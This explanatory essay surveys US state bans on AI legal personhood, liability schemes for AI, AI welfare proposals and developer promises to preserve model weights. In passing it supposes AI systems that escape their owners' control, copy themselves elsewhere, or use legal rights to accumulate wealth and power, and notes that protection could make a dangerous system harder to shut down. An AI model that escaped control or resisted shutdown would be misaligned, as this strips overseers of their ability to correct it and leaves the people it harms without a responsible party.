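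On 1 September 2026, AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted these four laws and bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House had passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it had not become law by then. Most state legislatures do not sit in the autumn, so the number of laws is probably still four. Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, announced another proposed ban in September, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

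The early bans had little to do with AI. Idaho's bill predated ChatGPT, and the debate at the time concerned environmentalism and animal rights. The list in the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) starts with AI but also includes bodies of water, atmospheric gases, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. The sponsor of North Dakota's ban, Cole Christensen, was instead worried that groups like the World Economic Forum wanted to phase out legislatures and leave the courts without authority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*.

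Since 2025 the bills have focused on AI, and their sponsors mostly talk about liability or religion. Cody Maynard of Oklahoma said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies must not be able to shift blame for accidents onto it. Thaddeus Claggett of Ohio wants to stop people from claiming in their defense that the AI did it, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). He also believes only humans are made in the image of God, and told reporters that a talking donkey would still not be human. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) also cites attempts to run chatbots for public office and the appointment of robots as chief executives.

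Sital Kalantry, a law professor in Seattle, asked the sponsors of the Idaho and Utah bills to explain them. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, concludes that the sponsors use human genes as the test of personhood. Both states' homicide laws protect embryos, which is consistent with that test. But both states also deliberately kept companies as legal persons, and companies have no genes.

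A ban on personhood does little for its sponsors' main practical aim, which is to stop companies from avoiding blame for what their AI does. An AI system that is not a legal person already cannot be held liable in court, and a company can still argue under a ban that nobody was at fault because the system acted by itself. According to Kalantry, California bars defendants in civil cases from pleading that their AI acted autonomously, and that rule needs no clause on AI's legal status.

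Missouri's *HB 1746* combines a declaration about AI's status with rules on liability. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' summary, the bill declares AI systems "non-sentient entities", denies them personhood, and bars them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. It also makes the owner or user responsible for harm, and the developer responsible for defects. Calling a system "aligned" would not remove that liability, and courts could hold a parent company liable if it had deliberately underfunded its AI subsidiary. All these liability rules would work equally well without the declaration that AI is non-sentient.

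### Whether the bans rule out weaker protection

The laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee probably allow AI to be protected without being made a person. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to animals in the same words as AI, yet both states punish cruelty to animals. A rule against mistreating AI systems would not make them persons, just as the rule against starving a horse does not make the horse a person. Tennessee's law only excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in its code, so a statute protecting AI could avoid that word.

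Letting someone sue in an AI system's name would be riskier in Utah. The Utah Legislature (2024) defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another person, without explaining whether one right is enough to make its holder a person. Under Kurki's bundle theory it would not be, but a judge who holds the traditional view, that any right makes its holder a person, might decide otherwise. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants, is asking a court to strike the law down as vague and unconstitutional (*Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, 2025).

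The bills in Missouri and Ohio would do more, because they would settle a disputed fact. British campaigners could use an old rule against avoidable suffering to protect lobsters once Parliament had recognised that lobsters are sentient. A statute declaring AI systems non-sentient "for all purposes" would instead keep every existing or future rule about suffering from applying to them, unless the legislature made an exception. Ohio's bill had not got beyond a House committee by April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*.

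In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, objects that none of these laws or bills expires, provides for scientific review, or distinguishes today's systems from later ones. Rost agrees that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade, and the laws and bills give legislatures no procedure for noticing if they turn out to be wrong. Rost would accept a ban that lapsed after ten years unless renewed, or one that legislators had to reconsider if a body such as the National Academies reported a real change in the science.

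Legislatures can repeal their own laws. Rost's better argument is that officials may stop considering repeal. In 1996 Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control to use its funds to promote gun control. The law did not ban research, but funding for research on gun violence then fell by 96%. Rost concedes that the AI bills do not address research funding. Rost also offers the British committee on animal sentience as a model. The Act that created the committee limits it to a list of animals, but the model is still useful because ministers can add invertebrates to the list without a new Act.

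### Letting AI hold assets and bear liability

Most proposals for AI personhood respond to harm for which nobody seems responsible, and have little to do with the welfare of AI systems. Brensing summarises two examples that Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave in 2025: an AI system that has escaped its owner's control, and an "orphan" whose owner has disappeared. Leibo and colleagues suggest treating personhood as a "flexible bundle of obligations", which legislators could put together differently for different uses.

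In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for damage they caused. The EU never adopted this status. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose and the law can hold them to account. In Argentina, President Javier Milei has proposed "non-human corporations".

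German law has a narrower tool called partial legal capacity, which gives an entity only the rights it needs for a particular purpose. For example, an unborn child in Germany can inherit, provided it is later born alive. In 2020 the legal scholar Jan-Erik Schirmer suggested applying this to AI through what he called a "reversed animal rule". It would reverse the German clause on animals by declaring that intelligent agents are not persons, then giving them the legal capacities their work for people requires.

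Brensing would use an existing legal form, the company. The AI system would act through an operating company, which could own assets, sign contracts and appear in court. A holding company above it, controlled by a human, could veto decisions or shut the system down, and would remain liable. Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU.

Brensing calls this legal personhood for AI, but the two companies are ordinary legal persons and the software gains no status of its own. The scheme therefore needs no new legal category, which is probably an advantage. It might be lawful in the states that have banned AI personhood, because, as AI Frontiers points out, their laws do not address whether non-persons may run a company. Missouri's bill, however, would cancel any appointment of an AI system as a director or manager.

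Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, opposes the whole approach. In *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), he accepts that states could give AI systems legal personality, but argues that none has to and all should refrain for now. He rejects the comparison with companies because a company is a group of people whose decisions one can ultimately trace. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an accident victim to claim from the car, which owns nothing. He also argues that trade does not require AI persons, since the law already recognises contracts that software makes on someone's behalf.

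The usual answer is to require AI systems to hold assets or carry insurance. Kalantry replies that nobody could guarantee these would be enough, because nobody knows how much harm the systems can do. The developer will almost always have more money than it has set aside for its product, so an injured person is better off suing the developer. Courts could in theory hold the company behind an AI "person" liable, as they can with sham companies, but they rarely use this power.

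Brensing's scheme partly answers this criticism because it keeps a holding company that is liable. But a holding company, like a driverless car with its own bank account, can have no money, and Brensing relies on the same exceptional power to hold the people behind it liable. Requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance would do more for victims than either company's legal form.

The laws on animals, embryos and human remains offer little guidance on responsibility for harm caused by AI. Medieval European courts sometimes put animals on trial, but none of the modern reforms made an animal or a corpse legally responsible for harm. Louisiana came closest by letting embryos "be sued" as juridical persons, but an embryo has no assets to pay damages.

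The company itself and the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master let a slave manage, are better precedents. The slave could trade with the money, and a creditor could generally recover from the master up to the value of the fund. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls it a sort of "proto-limited liability company". Chesterman thinks discarded slave law makes a poor argument, which is fair as a matter of persuasion. But as evidence, the *peculium* is consistent with much of the record on animals and the dead, because the claim on the fund protected creditors without changing the slave's status.

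Courts can also deal with a missing owner without creating a legal person. In the US Supreme Court case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the defendant was the casks, which had no rights or duties. Naming them as the defendant let a court decide who was entitled to them, in a ruling that bound everyone with an interest. The same procedure might work for an orphaned AI system, at least for seizing the machines it runs on. It would not help against a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

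### Fictional persons and legal identity

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, by Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard, argues that the debate confuses two kinds of legal person. A company is a fictional person, which the law creates and can abolish. A human being has a legal identity, which the law recognises rather than creates, and which brings basic rights such as due process and freedom from slavery. On this view, a river with legal personality is also a fictional person, because the legal person is really an organisation that acts for the river.

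Alexander and her colleagues think the law can probably handle today's AI systems as objects. Some future systems may be harder to treat this way, since people may want to marry a companion robot, leave it money or set it free. For a few advanced systems, they tentatively prefer legal identity to a company-like status. They expect hybrid categories to make the law less coherent.

American law on the dead partly supports the objection that hybrid statuses are incoherent. Federal prosecutors treated the remains from the Harvard morgue as stolen goods, while the families could not sue as owners. But quasi-property has lasted for about 150 years despite such inconsistencies, so incoherence alone does not make a hybrid fail. Legal identity for AI would also make an error more serious. If the law recognised a system's right to life, switching it off in an emergency could lead to litigation.

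### Protecting systems that may have interests

Some philosophers who work on AI care less about liability than about whether a system could be harmed, and two works from 2024 address that question without asking for personhood. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo, Jonathan Birch and others, recommends that companies acknowledge the question, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience* proposes that citizens' panels decide which precautions are proportionate once sentience is a realistic possibility.

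Another argument for protecting AI systems does not depend on their having feelings. Chesterman allows that laws against wantonly destroying "social robots", machines built to keep people company, might protect human sensibilities, much as cruelty statutes do. Corpses are a closer comparison than animals, since the law protects them without assuming they feel anything.

Brensing defends precaution on the grounds that protecting a system that has no interests wastes money and effort, while denying protection to one that can suffer could be a moral catastrophe. This comparison omits the possibility that protection could make a dangerous system harder to shut down, which would do far more harm than wasting money and effort. AI Frontiers adds that legal rights might help a rogue system accumulate wealth and power, though a sufficiently capable one might do so without them. A rule against cruel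 treatment carries less of this risk than a right to own property.

The record of intermediate statuses is more useful for proposals to protect AI systems, but these systems differ from animals, human remains and embryos in ways that affect every part of a rule.

It is often unclear what an intermediate status for AI would protect. Unlike a dog, which has one body, a model can run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer can alter it slightly and call it a new version. A rule might apply to the stored model (its weights, the numbers that training produces), to each running copy or to a single conversation. American courts refused to move the dust of the 11 September victims partly because there was no identifiable body to claim, and the Warnock committee set its limit on embryo research at the stage after which an embryo can no longer become two. British embryo law suggests regulating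 the laboratory instead. A licence for certain kinds of training would work without a count of the systems.

AI Frontiers warns that if each copy of an AI could vote, one company could create as many voters as it liked. Nobody proposes including voting rights in a protective status, but this risk is a reason to spell out what the status excludes.

Deciding which systems are sentient would also be harder than it was for lobsters. Birch's team could look for nerves that detect injury and watch whether a crab tended its wound. A language model has learned from so much human writing about pain that it can describe suffering whether or not it suffers. Evidence from inside the system may help more. In April 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported emotion-like representations inside a model that influence its behaviour. They cautioned that this does not show whether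 the model feels anything.

Researchers can buy crabs to study, but only the developer can examine the internals of most leading AI models. The company that would have to obey a welfare rule therefore also controls the evidence on whether the rule should apply. The families in the Harvard case had the same problem, because they needed the university's records to show what it had known. American museums could also avoid returning remains by listing them as unidentifiable. The law would have to require AI developers to give outside researchers access before it imposed any duty of care, and someone other than the developer would have to classify the results.

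It is also unclear who could sue if an AI system were mistreated. Pet owners can claim vets' bills from careless drivers, and relatives can sue over the mistreatment of a body. A company that mistreated its own model would be both the owner and the wrongdoer, so in this respect AI systems are closer to hens or unclaimed bodies than to pets. Users of AI companions are the closest equivalent to relatives. Kalantry accepts that people who rely on chatbots for emotional support have an interest in the chatbots' continuity. A law based on that interest might require a company to give notice before it withdraws a companion, but it would not protect a model that nobody relies on in this way, such as one that sorts invoices.

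Unlike an animal, a corpse or an embryo, however, an AI system can answer a judge's questions. It could in principle ask an advocate to object, or decline to pursue a complaint. The will theorists' usual argument against animal rights, that a dog cannot enforce or waive a duty, would therefore not apply to it. But the developer has trained the model in what to say about itself, and a user can often get a different answer by rephrasing the question. Courts would do well to treat its statements as a reason to investigate, at least until someone finds a way to check them.

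Money may be the hardest problem, as it has been for farm animals. Asking a company to stop running a profitable model would be like asking farmers to stop keeping hens. Keeping an old model in storage would cost the company much less.

### What companies have promised

Anthropic has publicly done the most on AI welfare. The Regulatory Review quotes it as calling its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". In 2025 Anthropic published a welfare assessment with a new model and let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models about their preferences before retiring them. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that developers should avoid building systems that seem conscious.

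No statute on animals, embryos or remains covers these promises, and the four state bans neither require nor forbid them. A company that breaks such a promise owes nothing to the model, which cannot be a party to a contract. If the promise misled customers, a consumer protection authority might act, but on the customers' behalf. Otherwise the company can change its policy at any time, and a buyer or bankruptcy administrator may be less committed to it than the people who wrote it.

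### A clause for AI, one step at a time

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights is a convenient test case because it is easy to tell whether a file has been kept. Suppose a state copied the animal clauses and enacted this: "AI systems are not mere property. The rules on property apply to them unless another law provides otherwise." A company in that state then decides to delete a retired model to save on storage costs.

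If only the clause were in force, the deletion would go ahead. A judge would turn to the second sentence, as German judges do with animals, find no other law on AI, and apply the rules on property, which let owners destroy what they own. The clause would not bring an AI system under an older rule, as Britain's recognition did for lobsters, because "not mere property" does not settle a question of fact. Some Polish judges have used their country's clause to interpret other provisions differently, but here there would be no provision to interpret.

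If the law required companies to keep the weights of every publicly released model for twenty years after its retirement, deleting them sooner would be unlawful. But the only party with an ordinary legal interest in the model would be the company that wants to delete it. Users could complain, though a court would probably find that the law gives them no claim.

An enforcer could be a regulator with the power to inspect storage, or a recognised association like those that can sue over animal welfare in some German states. Those associations have brought few cases, which favours a regulator. An association might still be useful as a check on a regulator that does nothing.

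The usual legal remedies are poorly suited to the unlawful deletion of an AI model. Compensation has no natural recipient, and a declaration that the company acted unlawfully is useless once the last copy is gone. The law would need to allow injunctions against planned deletions and set fines large enough to discourage secret ones. It would also need an exception for models that are too dangerous to keep.

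| What the law contains | What happens to the retired model |
|---|---|
| The clause alone | The company deletes it lawfully |
| The clause and a duty to keep it | The company deletes it unlawfully, and nobody can sue |
| The clause, the duty and a regulator who can only report | The regulator publishes a critical report |
| The clause, the duty, a regulator, injunctions and fines | A court can stop the deletion |
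| The duty, the regulator, injunctions and fines, without the clause | A court can stop the deletion |

The model does equally well in the last two rows. The clause might have helped the duty pass; in Germany, the idea of animals as fellow creatures accompanied the rule on vets' bills. But it could equally have used up legislators' interest or provoked a ban like Missouri's.

It is also uncertain whether the model would gain anything from being stored. British clinics can now legally keep embryos frozen for much longer than before, but the extra time helps an embryo only if someone may eventually use it. If an AI system has interests, what happens to it during training or daily use may matter far more than whether its file is kept. Duties covering training and use would be much harder to write, since nobody yet knows which treatment would harm the system.

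The clause might help when it is unclear what the duty covers. Suppose the statute does not define "model", and the company keeps the original model but deletes a version it had adapted for one customer. Under the clause, AI systems are not mere property, which would give a judge a reason to read "model" broadly. A definition in the statute would settle the matter more reliably.
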